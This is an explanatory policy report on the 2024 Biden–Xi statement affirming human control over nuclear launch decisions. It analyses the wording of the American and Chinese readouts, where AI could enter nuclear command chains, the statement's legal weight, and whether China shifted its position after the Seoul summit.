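# The November 2024 Biden–Xi Statement on Human Control of Nuclear Weapons

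## The Lima meeting and the nuclear decisions it concerned

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They signed no joint document, but each government published its own summary of the meeting, called a readout, and both readouts include the sentence on human control. This "Lima sentence" was about artificial intelligence (AI), although it does not contain the term.

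The two presidents met beside the annual summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of Pacific Rim economies. Donald Trump had won the US election eleven days earlier and would replace Biden on 20 January 2025. Analysts at the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) described expectations for the meeting as modest. According to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024), the meeting lasted 90 minutes and also covered Taiwan, the South China Sea, North Korean troops in Russia, and Xi's complaints about US export controls on advanced chips.

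Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters afterwards that the United States and China had never made this statement before. When a reporter asked how imminent the danger was, he replied, according to the White House transcript, that nobody was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He was concerned about a slower risk, that two nuclear powers with strong AI industries might prove unable to agree on anything about nuclear weapons or AI. Sullivan classed the statement as nuclear risk reduction, meaning practices that help states avoid mistakes and miscalculation, rather than arms control, which deals with how many weapons a state has and where it puts them. He predicted no further steps, and he had no assurance that Trump's team would carry the agreement forward.

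### From a warning to a launch order

A leader deciding whether to use nuclear weapons does so near the end of a chain of machines and people. This whole chain, called nuclear command and control, consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and transmits the order.

The American version is much better documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives an estimate of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the demand on the American system as "always/never". It must always let the military carry out a president's order, under any conditions, and must never let a weapon go off by accident or without that order. These aims are in tension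 because making the system faster and more automatic helps ensure that an order is carried out but also raises the risk of accidental or unauthorized use.

If Russia launched a missile from a silo, infrared satellites would detect the heat of its engines within minutes, and radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain would then track it through the middle of its flight. The next step is to assess whether an attack is really under way. For this the United States relies on what the Congressional Research Service calls "dual phenomenology", which means using two independent sources that work by different physical principles, such as an infrared satellite and a radar. A glitch that causes a false reading in one kind of sensor is unlikely to affect the other at the same moment. Officers at command centres, including one inside the Pentagon, review the data and pass a credible warning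 up the chain of command.

The president then joins an emergency call with the defense secretary and senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top-ranking officer. A separate Congressional Research Service paper on launch authority describes the next steps. The advisers describe the attack and the options for responding. A military aide who stays close to the president carries the "football", a satchel that reportedly contains prepared war plans. The president can choose one of these or, if time allows, ask Strategic Command, which controls US nuclear forces, to draw up another. To prove the order is genuine, the president gives codes from a card known as the "biscuit". The order goes to the Pentagon and Strategic Command, and coded messages carry it to missile silos, bombers and submarines.

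A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that detection, assessment and the launch procedure would leave the president less than ten minutes to decide whether to launch. That estimate assumes the president wants to fire before the incoming warheads land. The president can also wait, since bombers can take off early and missile submarines at sea would probably survive. Defenders of the present system base much of their case on that option.

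### Where software sits in the chain

Automation entered this chain decades ago. Mishra and Reiner (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that early-warning systems use rule-based programs to recognise a missile launch and work out its path, then pass the result to human operators to check. These programs are deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. Nuclear planners have historically preferred such software because people can inspect and verify its logic.

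Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, describe the American chain in more detail and add where they expect newer AI to enter it. They use open sources, and some of the right-hand column below is inferred from official hints.

| Stage | Software at work now | Where newer AI could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Programs that pick out launch signatures and flight paths in satellite and radar data | Faster recognition of unusual patterns |
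| Assessment | Algorithms that merge sensor feeds, characterise the threat and raise an alert above preset thresholds | Combining many more kinds of data; telling warheads from decoys |
| Advice | Displays of options and their consequences at command centres | Recommending courses of action; generating and re-ranking strike options as events change |
| Decision | None; the president chooses | None proposed |
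| Authentication and order | Programs that compose authenticated launch messages after a person has decided | Finding working routes for messages while under attack |

Some of the newer kind is already in use at the front end. At NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air-defence command, a tool called Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 sensors into one picture. Operators previously had to look at separate systems. Outsiders are partly guessing about the rest, because every nuclear-armed state is secretive about these systems. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), report an assumption that AI in nuclear command mainly does support work, such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and is not used for targeting or crisis advice.

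The table also shows why a promise about the decision alone may be narrow. Nobody proposes to automate the decision itself (the fourth row), but a president with ten minutes cannot inspect the radar data and would have to rely on the results of the first three steps. Most of the plausible uses of AI in the chain are decision-support systems, which gather or interpret information for a human who decides, or recommend options to that person. Neither government has defined "human control" for the Lima sentence, so its wording does not settle how much decision support it allows.

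### Who gives the order

In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025), a study of American launch authority, dates this rule of "sole authority" to 1948, when the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, adopted a paper leaving the use of atomic weapons to the chief executive. The Pentagon reaffirmed the rule in a report to Congress dated 7 November 2024, nine days before the Lima meeting. The president can consult advisers but does not need their agreement or that of Congress, and neither can overrule the order. Officers are required to obey only legal orders, but the Congressional Research Service expects that doubts about legality would lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

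In China, the order to use nuclear weapons comes from the top of the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces and is chaired by Xi. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) quotes at length from a report on this arrangement that the Chinese government submitted to a nuclear treaty conference in April 2026. According to the report, command is "highly centralized", forces keep a "moderate" level of alert in normal times, and the commission raises the level when a nuclear threat appears. The quoted passage refers to the commission throughout and does not specify whether its chairman could act alone. SIPRI's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* notes that China has released limited official information about its nuclear command structure, so outsiders cannot describe the Chinese chain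 of command in as much detail as the American one.

Western analysts have pieced together six stages of Chinese alert: everyday readiness, three rising classes of preparation, a preparatory order that sets the timing, and a formal launch order from the commission. China also keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, separate from their missiles, which adds a further check. Kristensen and colleagues think Xi's purges of senior officers make the leadership less willing to hand warheads to the military in peacetime. Even if software recommended a launch, many people would have to act before a warhead stored in a mountain depot could be used.

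### Arsenals, warning time and false alarms

The US nuclear arsenal is about six times the size of China's. China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, according to Kristensen and Korda, up from around 600 a year earlier. They estimate that the United States and Russia together held about 83 per cent of the world's 9,745 usable warheads and that Russia had close to 4,400, which leaves roughly 3,700 for the United States. Press figures above 5,000 for the United States seem to include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. China's arsenal is the fastest-growing, but even the 1,000 warheads that the Pentagon projects for 2030 would amount to only about a quarter of the US stockpile, as SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) points out.

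The countries' nuclear forces differ even more in readiness. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide are on ballistic missiles at high alert, and nearly all of them are American or Russian. Kristensen and Korda think China may have deployed a small number of warheads, perhaps up to 34, with its operational forces.

High alert makes it possible to launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after sensors detect an incoming attack but before it can destroy them. The Pentagon believes China is moving toward this posture, citing hundreds of new silos for quick-firing missiles, a likely total of five early-warning satellites by early 2025, and exercises in what Chinese sources call "early warning counterstrike". In one drill in November 2021, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes, and its commander ordered a launch on the spot instead of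 an evacuation. Kristensen and colleagues are more cautious. The account of the drill did not specify whether the unit had a nuclear role, and in their view the silos and satellites could just as well serve to protect the force in a crisis without any formal change of posture. A move toward launch on warning would matter for AI because a force that must fire within minutes needs machine speed far more than one that can wait for days.

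China combines these preparations with a policy of no first use, a pledge not to use nuclear weapons unless an enemy has attacked it with them first. Beijing repeated the pledge in a white paper in late 2025, although Chinese officials have in the past said privately that a conventional attack on China's nuclear forces might be an exception. The United States has never made such a pledge and deliberately keeps its intentions ambiguous. No first use is in some tension with launch on warning, because a state that launches before any enemy weapon has hit it relies on its sensors to detect the attack, and if they are wrong, it uses nuclear weapons first without knowing it.

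A state can also settle part of the decision in advance through pre-delegation, which gives someone other than the head of state, or a mechanism, authority to use nuclear weapons under set conditions. President Dwight Eisenhower gave some senior American commanders such authority in the late 1950s, in case an attack cut them off from Washington. The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, which by most accounts could pass launch authority to a small crew in a bunker if sensors registered nuclear explosions and contact with the military leadership had failed. The Chinese alert stages differ on paper, since designated base commanders gain the authority to launch at the fourth stage, but only on a formal order from the commission. Pre-delegation complicates any rule about human control, because a person may have made the relevant decision months before the launch, knowing nothing about the actual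 crisis.

The standard example of a person stopping a false nuclear alarm is Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air-defence forces. On the night of 26 September 1983, he was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch, and then four more. Petrov had no power to launch anything. His job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he told them it was false. His reasons came partly from outside the data. He thought a real American attack was unlikely to begin with five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had mistaken sunlight glinting off high clouds for missiles. Petrov assessed warnings and ranked well below anyone with authority to decide on a launch, so a rule requiring human control of only the final decision would not have guaranteed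 that a human held his post.

American sensors also produced false warnings during the Cold War. Critics of prompt launch argue that a president who had acted on one within the 30-minute window would have started a nuclear war. Defenders answer that no president would read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack, and that a president can always choose to wait. Both arguments depend on people having enough time and authority to question a machine's warning.

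Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own, though they have made no formal commitments to renounce one. The Pentagon had already declared in 2022 that it would keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions, so the United States was repeating existing policy in Lima. China had not made such a statement before. Did Beijing change its policy that day, or only state its existing practice? Did the Lima statement change either country's nuclear forces, or what the two governments were willing to discuss afterwards?

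## What the American and Chinese texts say

The evidence for what Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima is what each government published separately. The White House released its readout on 16 November, the day of the meeting. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two documents on 17 November. Its readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), is time-stamped 08:28. At 12:04 the ministry added a commentary by its spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). Each document has one short passage on AI, which contains the Lima sentence.

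| Clause | White House readout | Chinese readout | Spokesperson's overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier talks on AI | "Candid and constructive" | Same | Same |
| UN resolutions on AI | Each side co-sponsored the other's | Same | Same |
| AI risk and safety | Need to "address the risks of AI systems" and improve AI safety | Absent | Need to "deal with risks of AI systems" and "make AI safer" |
| International cooperation; AI for good | Need "affirmed" | Need "affirmed" | Need "affirmed" |
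| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Need to maintain it "affirmed" | Need to maintain it "stressed" | Need to maintain it "affirmed" |
| AI in the military field | Need to weigh the risks and develop it in "a prudent and responsible manner" | Absent | Need to weigh the risks and take "a prudent and responsible attitude" |

The words about nuclear weapons are identical in all three English texts, apart from the verb introducing them. The rest of the overview follows the White House passage in the same order with slightly different vocabulary. The two sides may have agreed on the passage beforehand, with the ministry then translating a Chinese version back into English, or the ministry may have consulted the American readout when writing the overview. Either way, Beijing published the whole passage under its own name and listed its contents among the "common understandings"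 of the meeting.

The gaps in the Chinese readout therefore do not show that Xi rejected the clauses on AI safety and military AI, but they did affect what some Chinese readers saw. The Shanghai daily *Wenhui Bao* printed the short readout on 18 November, even though the overview had appeared the day before. The short version included the statement that humans should control the nuclear decision, but omitted the risks of AI and restraint in military AI.

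The nuclear line comes at the end of the main body of the Chinese readout, which the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, saw as a possible sign of Chinese reluctance. This is thin evidence, because the readout covers Xi's remarks, then Biden's, then the points they shared, and AI is the last of those points. Whoever shortened the AI passage dropped two clauses but kept the nuclear one, which hardly suggests that Beijing wanted to hide it.

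### The Chinese wording

In Chinese, the Lima sentence is not a separate sentence. In the version that Han and Yang wrote for Xinhua, China's state news agency, it is the last clause of a long sentence about AI governance:

应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定

The Chinese clause consists of 应 ("should"), 维持 ("maintain"), 由人类控制 ("control by humans") and 核武器使用的决定 ("the decision on the use of nuclear weapons"). A close translation is "should maintain human control of the decision on the use of nuclear weapons". In the full sentence, the two presidents first state their view that their governments have had candid and constructive talks on AI governance and have co-sponsored each other's UN resolutions. They then affirm that the two sides need to strengthen international cooperation and promote AI for good. The nuclear clause comes last.

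The ministry's English readout uses the word "stressed", but the Chinese sentence contains no equivalent. The verb nearest to the clause is 确认, which means "affirm" or "confirm". "Stressed" was a translator's choice, so it is not evidence of a difference between the two governments' positions.

The Chinese text also ties the nuclear clause more closely to AI than the English does. The Chinese puts the clause in the same sentence as the reference to AI, while the English makes it a separate sentence that can be quoted in full without mentioning AI.

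The Chinese wording, unlike the English, can also mean that the two sides should uphold "the decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons". On that reading, "decision" refers to a policy already adopted, and the principle would be wider, because humans would control the use of the weapons as a whole, not just the choice to use them. But both of the ministry's English versions have "human control over the decision", so it is hard to argue that Beijing meant anything else.

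### What each word commits them to

News reports made the statement sound firmer than it was. According to Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024), the two presidents "agreed" that people should make these decisions. The Public's Radio (2024), a US broadcaster, used the same verb. Neither government used it in the passage on AI, which affirms a need. Affirming a need means stating that something is necessary, whereas agreeing means accepting an arrangement with someone else, and committing means promising to act in a certain way. The ministry did use "agreed" in the paragraph just before the one on AI, where the presidents "agreed" to keep up the momentum of their communication. The Chinese verb there, 同意, also means "agree".

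The White House readout does not contain the word "agreed." It also uses "affirmed" for several other shared points, including the need to keep military channels open, so the verb does not show that the drafters singled out the nuclear sentence for weaker wording.

The word "maintain" implies that humans already control the decision to use nuclear weapons in both countries, as does the Chinese 维持. Neither side therefore has to change anything to comply, and each president accepted without any inspection that the other's system was under human control. The word also implies that the arrangements of November 2024 were worth preserving, so the automation already in them, such as programs that recognise a missile launch, presumably counts as compatible with human control.

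No wider agreement supplies the missing definition of "human control". The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which the US-based group last reviewed in July 2026, describes a "broad but loose consensus" among nuclear-armed states but no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI tools in nuclear operations. The closest equivalent is a set of Pentagon terms from 2012. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon needs a person to select and authorise the target. A human "on the loop" can stop a weapon that otherwise acts without permission. In a fully automated system, people have neither role.

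This vocabulary was made for operators of individual weapons, and it fits the decision to launch nuclear weapons badly. A president who orders a launch because a screen shows an attack is "in the loop" even if the screen is wrong and nobody had time to question it. Some experts want more than a human's presence. Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), for example, calls for "meaningful human control" in nuclear decision-making. But "meaningful" also needs a definition, and Russia has opposed the phrase in international agreements because international law does not clearly define it. The Lima sentence also does not specify which human must be in control, so a president, a duty officer and a base commander with pre-delegated authority would all qualify.

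The statement calls for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", which leaves out the warning and advice that come before the decision and the execution that follows. It also leaves out other dangerous choices, such as raising alert levels, dispersing mobile launchers or taking warheads out of storage, which a rival may mistake for a decision to use the weapons. The English text doesn't cover the decision to stop a nuclear exchange, though the Chinese "decision on the use" could be read to include it. The United States, Britain and France had already used broader wording in 2022, when they promised to keep humans involved in "informing and executing" such decisions.

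The sentence does not specify whose weapons it concerns. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that "neither of their nations" would hand over control, but the official texts do not mention the two nations in this way. Biden and Xi affirmed a general need, which applies as much to Russia or North Korea as to their own countries. This wording was easier to affirm because neither president had to describe or promise anything about his own forces.

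Both sides supplied the missing reference to AI elsewhere. Free Malaysia Today quotes the American side calling the sentence a statement about "the intersection of artificial intelligence and nuclear doctrine". *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), a brief Xinhua item on the Chinese government's website, added the words "instead of AI" after "human control". The omission still affects what the sentence covers. The sentence alone applies to any machine, including a simple trigger that follows fixed rules, but if it is read as part of the AI passage, it might not cover such a trigger, because the trigger's designers could say that it contains no AI.

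### Five test cases

The sentence as a whole has two plausible readings. The narrow reading, based on the words "the decision", requires a person to make the final choice to use nuclear weapons but restricts no other step in the chain. The broad reading, based on the word "control", also requires that people be able to understand, question and override whatever shapes that choice or carries it out, because a leader who can only approve a machine's conclusion has little control. Five hypothetical cases show how much the two readings differ.

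Suppose an AI system classifies a radar track over the Arctic as an incoming warhead. The narrow reading allows this even if no officer checks the result, because the leader still decides how to respond. The broad reading would also allow the system, since ordinary software already does similar work and the two presidents spoke of maintaining the present state of affairs. But it would require that someone be able to examine the evidence and reject the classification, as Petrov did in 1983. It would also raise a question about dual phenomenology, because if one AI model interprets both the satellite and radar feeds, a flaw in the model could produce the same mistake twice, and the officers would believe they had confirmation.

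Suppose a leader has perhaps eight minutes to respond, and an AI decision-support system presents four options with a recommended one at the top. Someone who reads the statement narrowly would have no objection, even if the leader takes the first option after a few seconds. Someone who reads it broadly would want to know whether the leader could see why the system preferred that option, ask for others, and hear from an adviser who disagreed. But it is hard to say where advice turns into control. Human staff also decide in advance which plans a president will see, and nobody concludes that the president has lost control of the decision. A broad reader can therefore demand conditions on the ranking but cannot plausibly say the statement bans it, and an outsider could hardly tell whether a government had met those conditions.

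The Lima sentence does not clearly forbid **an automatic retaliation system that a human switched on beforehand**, though many people would expect it to. Suppose a leader activates a system during a crisis, with instructions to launch if sensors detect nuclear explosions on the capital and all contact with the leadership is lost. On the narrow reading, one can argue that a human made the decision, because the leader gave a conditional order and the machine only established that the condition was met. One can also argue the reverse from the same words, because "the decision to use" might mean the choice made in the actual emergency, which no person makes. On the broad reading, humans have more clearly given up control, because the machine judges whether the attack happened and nobody can reconsider. If the system instead passed launch authority to officers in a bunker, a person would still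 decide, and even someone who takes the broad reading might accept it, provided the officers had some way to check what had happened.

**AI that retargets a missile after an order.** A leader orders a strike on a mobile launcher, the launcher moves before the missile is fired, and an AI system assigns a new target. The leader has already decided to use nuclear weapons, so the narrow reading permits the change. Under the broad reading, it depends on what the leader decided. If the order was to destroy that launcher wherever it went, the system is carrying out the order. If the new target is a command post beside a city, the system has changed how many people will die and perhaps how the enemy will respond, which are things a leader weighs before giving an order. The 2022 Western formula also covers the execution of the decision, so it would at least apply to this case, whereas the Lima sentence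 leaves it unclear when a decision ends.

**An AI-run conventional strike on the other side's command system** uses no nuclear weapon, so the narrow reading does not apply. The broad reading could apply only indirectly. An attack on communications could cut a leader off from the nuclear forces, and fear of such an attack gives a government a reason to delegate launch authority or automate retaliation in advance. If both presidents consider human control necessary, the argument goes, neither country should destroy the other's ability to exercise it. That is a lot to infer from one sentence about decisions. The clause on developing military AI in a prudent and responsible manner fits the case better, but it is one of the two clauses missing from the Chinese readout. This is the only one of the five cases in which it matters which of the three texts one consults.

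The sentence therefore allows all five on its most permissive reading. On any reading, it rules out a machine that launches nuclear weapons without any person ever having decided that they should be used. The United States had already published a longer formula, which gives the narrow reading some support, since American drafters knew how to include warning and execution when they wanted to. This argument would be strong for a treaty, whose negotiators choose words with disputes in mind, but it is weaker for a readout, which officials write quickly to summarise a 90-minute conversation.

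### Legal standing

The Lima sentence is a political statement and is not legally binding on either country. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. Two separate, unsigned readouts do not meet that definition. They have no clauses that name parties, set a duration or provide for withdrawal. The American text is now on an archived copy of the Biden White House website, which is labelled "frozen in time".

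The sentence also makes no provision for verification. If Washington suspected that Beijing had automated part of its launch process, it would have no right under the sentence to information and no procedure for complaint. Inspection would be difficult even with a treaty. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but they cannot see what software runs in a command bunker or how much an officer relies on it.

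States sometimes bind themselves through public statements alone. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France was legally bound by its announcements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The court looked for an intention to be bound, and found one because French leaders had publicly declared what France would do. Biden and Xi "affirmed the need" to maintain human control but did not declare what either country would do, so it would be very difficult to read their statement as a similar commitment.

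No broader set of rules supplies the details missing from the sentence either. SIPRI (2025) found that no governance framework dealt specifically with AI in nuclear systems, and that existing initiatives concentrated on human control over decisions. According to the Lowy Institute, Sullivan presented the statement as a starting point that would need much more work through military channels.

The American and Chinese governments issued a more formal text, a joint declaration with Russia, when Xi, Trump and Russian President Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) presents it as one document in the name of all three, with four numbered points. It uses verbs that the Lima sentence lacks: the three countries "committed" to reform the United Nations and "will conduct a dialogue" on reducing nuclear risks. However, Arms Control Association's *China, Russia,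 U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that the declaration set out no steps to limit arsenals or manage nuclear risks. The declaration also does not mention AI or human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

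## The case that China changed its position

The Lima sentence binds neither country, but it could still reflect a change in China's position, and American officials hinted that it did. At the Lima briefing, a reporter reminded Jake Sullivan that Beijing had refused to back a similar text in Seoul two months earlier, and asked whether its stance had changed. According to the White House transcript, Sullivan declined to speak for Chinese decision-making. Asked again, he compared the meeting with the previous Biden–Xi summit, at Woodside, California, in November 2023: "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

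Analysts at USIP wrote that China had never made such a statement before. *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) called it "a big victory" for Biden, because China had resisted a public declaration until then. Sullivan made a longer argument after leaving office, in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). He conceded that the statement may look like low-hanging fruit, since hardly any reasonable person wants AI to control nuclear weapons, but wrote that with the Chinese government "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit". In his account, Beijing is sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk, and talking to Washington about this subject would distance it somewhat from Moscow, which had opposed similar language in international bodies.

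Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. The United States had asked China to state that humans would control the use of nuclear weapons, and China had not done so.
2. In Lima, China did so publicly, in the name of its president.
3. It was still refusing to negotiate about its nuclear arsenal, so a general warming toward arms control cannot explain the statement.
4. Something in China's policy must therefore have moved.

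The published texts confirm that China made the statement. China's refusal to negotiate is also well documented. In his June 2023 *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan for the Arms Control Association*, Sullivan complained that China would not disclose the size of its nuclear forces or notify others of missile launches. Arms Control Association's *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (2024) noted that China had so far declined to consult on nuclear risk reduction. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (May 2026) reported that China was still refusing to discuss stockpile numbers.

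It is less clear that this refusal helps the argument. In June 2024, five months before the Lima meeting, US Deputy Secretary of State Kurt Campbell had already said that China was reluctant to discuss anything that implied limits on its arsenal but might be willing to talk about other nuclear issues, including AI (The Washington Times, 2024). AI may have been the only nuclear subject on which Beijing could give Washington something without discussing its warheads.

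### The requests before Lima

American officials wanted China to match wording that France, the United Kingdom and the United States had used in 2022. That summer, the three countries submitted a working paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), to a review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty recognises them, Russia and China as nuclear powers, and diplomats call the five the P5. In the paper, the three governments promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The promise applies to any technology, and the paper does not mention AI.

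The three countries' ministers issued a separate statement on 1 August 2022, which the UK government published as *Joint ministerial statement by the UK, US and France* (2022). It refers to the working paper but does not repeat the promise on human control.

China's absence from the 2022 paper does not amount to a refusal. The three governments wrote the paper in their own names, and much of it would have been unacceptable to Beijing. It condemns Russia's "reckless nuclear actions" and encourages other states to publish information about their nuclear doctrine and budgets.

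The requests came later. In his June 2023 speech, Sullivan listed several measures that the P5 could take together, including keeping a "human-in-the-loop" for the command, control and employment of nuclear weapons. Deccan Herald reported this as an attempt to establish a global accord. On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, made a more direct request after a journalist asked him about human decision-making when cyberattacks move very fast. Dean was not sure that the question concerned nuclear weapons, but he restated the American position that only a human would decide to use them. He then added, according to the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024), "We would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation". The Edge Malaysia reported this as an official "urging" the two countries to act, which is a little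 strong for one remark in a question-and-answer session, though it was a public request that named China.

Dean also described the Western promise more narrowly than the 2022 paper did. The paper covers every action critical to informing and executing a decision, but he mentioned only the decision itself. The Lima sentence has the same narrow scope, so people who think China changed its position can point out that Beijing eventually agreed to almost exactly what Dean had asked for.

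The most direct evidence of a Chinese refusal comes from Geneva, where American and Chinese officials met in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. The Washington Times reported in June that Tarun Chhabra, the director of technology at the National Security Council, had said at a conference that China rejected limits on AI in its nuclear forces at the talks. If so, Chinese officials turned down an American request in person six months before their president affirmed the principle of human control.

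However, the account of the refusal is the reporter's paraphrase. In the quoted remarks, Chhabra stated the American policy of keeping autonomous systems away from launch decisions and said that all countries should sign up to it, but he did not describe China's answer. The paraphrase is also vague about what China rejected, since "limits on AI use" for nuclear forces could cover much more than the launch decision. GZERO Media's later article *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) treated the refusal as a White House disclosure, but supported this only with the same quotations from Chhabra. In an opinion piece for The Hill, *China won't rule out AI-controlled nuclear weapons*, the commentator Gordon Chang took the refusal as a sign that China would automate its launch decisions. A few months later, Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so either China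 had changed its mind or Chang had read too much into the refusal.

Sullivan's comparison with Woodside has a similar weakness, since it shows a change in China's position only if the Americans had already asked for the statement by then. In his essay, Sullivan wrote that the negotiation took more than a year, which would put the first request at Woodside or earlier. But in a PBS interview, *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* (2026), he said it took "nearly a year". In that case the talks began after Woodside, which would explain why the summit produced no such agreement.

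### The Seoul summit

On 9 and 10 September 2024, governments met in Seoul for the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). According to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), more than 90 states sent representatives and 61 supported the final document, the "Blueprint for Action". China attended but did not endorse it. The organisers had not invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine.

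The full text, REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), repeats the 2022 formula on "informing and executing" nuclear decisions almost word for word, calls it "especially crucial", and adds that this does not prejudice the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons. China's refusal looks more significant because China had endorsed the modest "call to action" from the previous summit, in The Hague in 2023, and so had no general objection to statements of this kind. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* lists wording on weapons of mass destruction among the additions made in Seoul, and that wording is in the same paragraph as the nuclear clause.

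The nuclear clause is half of one of the Blueprint's 20 numbered paragraphs, but news coverage made it look like the main subject. Fortune (2024) opened its report with the clause and quoted it without the words about informing and executing decisions. GZERO Media used the same shortened quotation and described the whole agreement as a promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control. The reporter who questioned Sullivan in Lima understood the agreement in much the same way.

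Endorsing the Blueprint also meant endorsing its other provisions. One paragraph calls for strong controls to stop "irresponsible actors" from acquiring military AI. Beijing could have read this as support for American export controls on chips, which Xi complained about in Lima, although the paragraph also calls for governments to preserve equitable access to civilian AI. Another paragraph acknowledges an American-led political declaration on military AI, which 54 states, not including China, had joined by May 2024.

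These are guesses about motive, because the Chinese government did not explain its decision. When a Chinese broadcaster raised the summit at the foreign ministry's briefing the next day, spokesperson Mao Ning listed China's principles for governing AI and said that other participants had received them well (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024*). She mentioned neither nuclear weapons nor the Blueprint, and Fox News (2024) noted that she gave no reason for withholding support. The state-run Global Times, in *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), complained that foreign media had "hyped" the matter. It reported that the head of the Chinese delegation, Ma Shengkun, had urged major powers to respect other countries' security concerns and avoid an arms race, but it did not explain the refusal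 either.

Mao's list is still useful for reading the Lima texts. Two of her principles, taking "a prudent and responsible attitude" and developing AI "for good", reappeared two months later in the AI passage of the Chinese overview, so those clauses repeated what China had already said. Nothing in her account of Seoul corresponds to the clause on nuclear weapons. If China changed its position on AI in Lima, it did so in that clause.

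### What the refusals can prove

Declining to endorse a document is weak evidence of opposing any one part of it. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI*, 30 of the countries in Seoul did not endorse the Blueprint. Most of them have no nuclear weapons, and their decision is not good evidence that they oppose human control of those weapons.

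Governments also refuse to discuss one issue in order to gain something on another. Rand (2024), in *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues*, warned of this a few weeks before the Seoul summit. She cited Russia, which had repeatedly refused arms control negotiations with the United States by linking them to the war in Ukraine. She thought that states might likewise refuse to discuss AI in nuclear command until they received security guarantees, such as cuts in weapons that threaten their ability to strike back. A state that refuses for this reason may have no objection to human control. Rand was describing a general risk and had no evidence about China's motives, but the possibility makes refusal alone weaker evidence that a state opposes human control.

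The texts also differ in scope, which is a more serious problem. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that both countries have been exploring AI in the wider command system, which the Lima sentence does not cover. A government could consistently accept human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons while rejecting any restriction on AI in warning, advice and execution. Such a government would have declined the Seoul document and accepted the Lima sentence without changing its mind. On this account Washington, not China, changed its position, by settling for less than the formula it had published in 2022.

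Seoul is therefore poor evidence that China changed its position, though it is the example people cite most readily. Dean's appeal is better evidence, because he asked for a statement about the decision alone. China did not make one for six months. The delay could mean resistance, but six months is not long in diplomacy, and a government may prefer to make a statement at a summit, where it can get credit, rather than in reply to an official at an online briefing.

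Even if China did refuse the commitment and later accept it, it may have been revealing a policy it already had. The Western governments did this in 2022, when they introduced their promise with the words "Consistent with long-standing policy". China had also given some signs of its views. SIPRI (2026) notes that China advocated human control of "relevant weapon systems" at the United Nations in 2021, and experts told GZERO Media that Beijing had signalled support for the idea while avoiding direct official statements.

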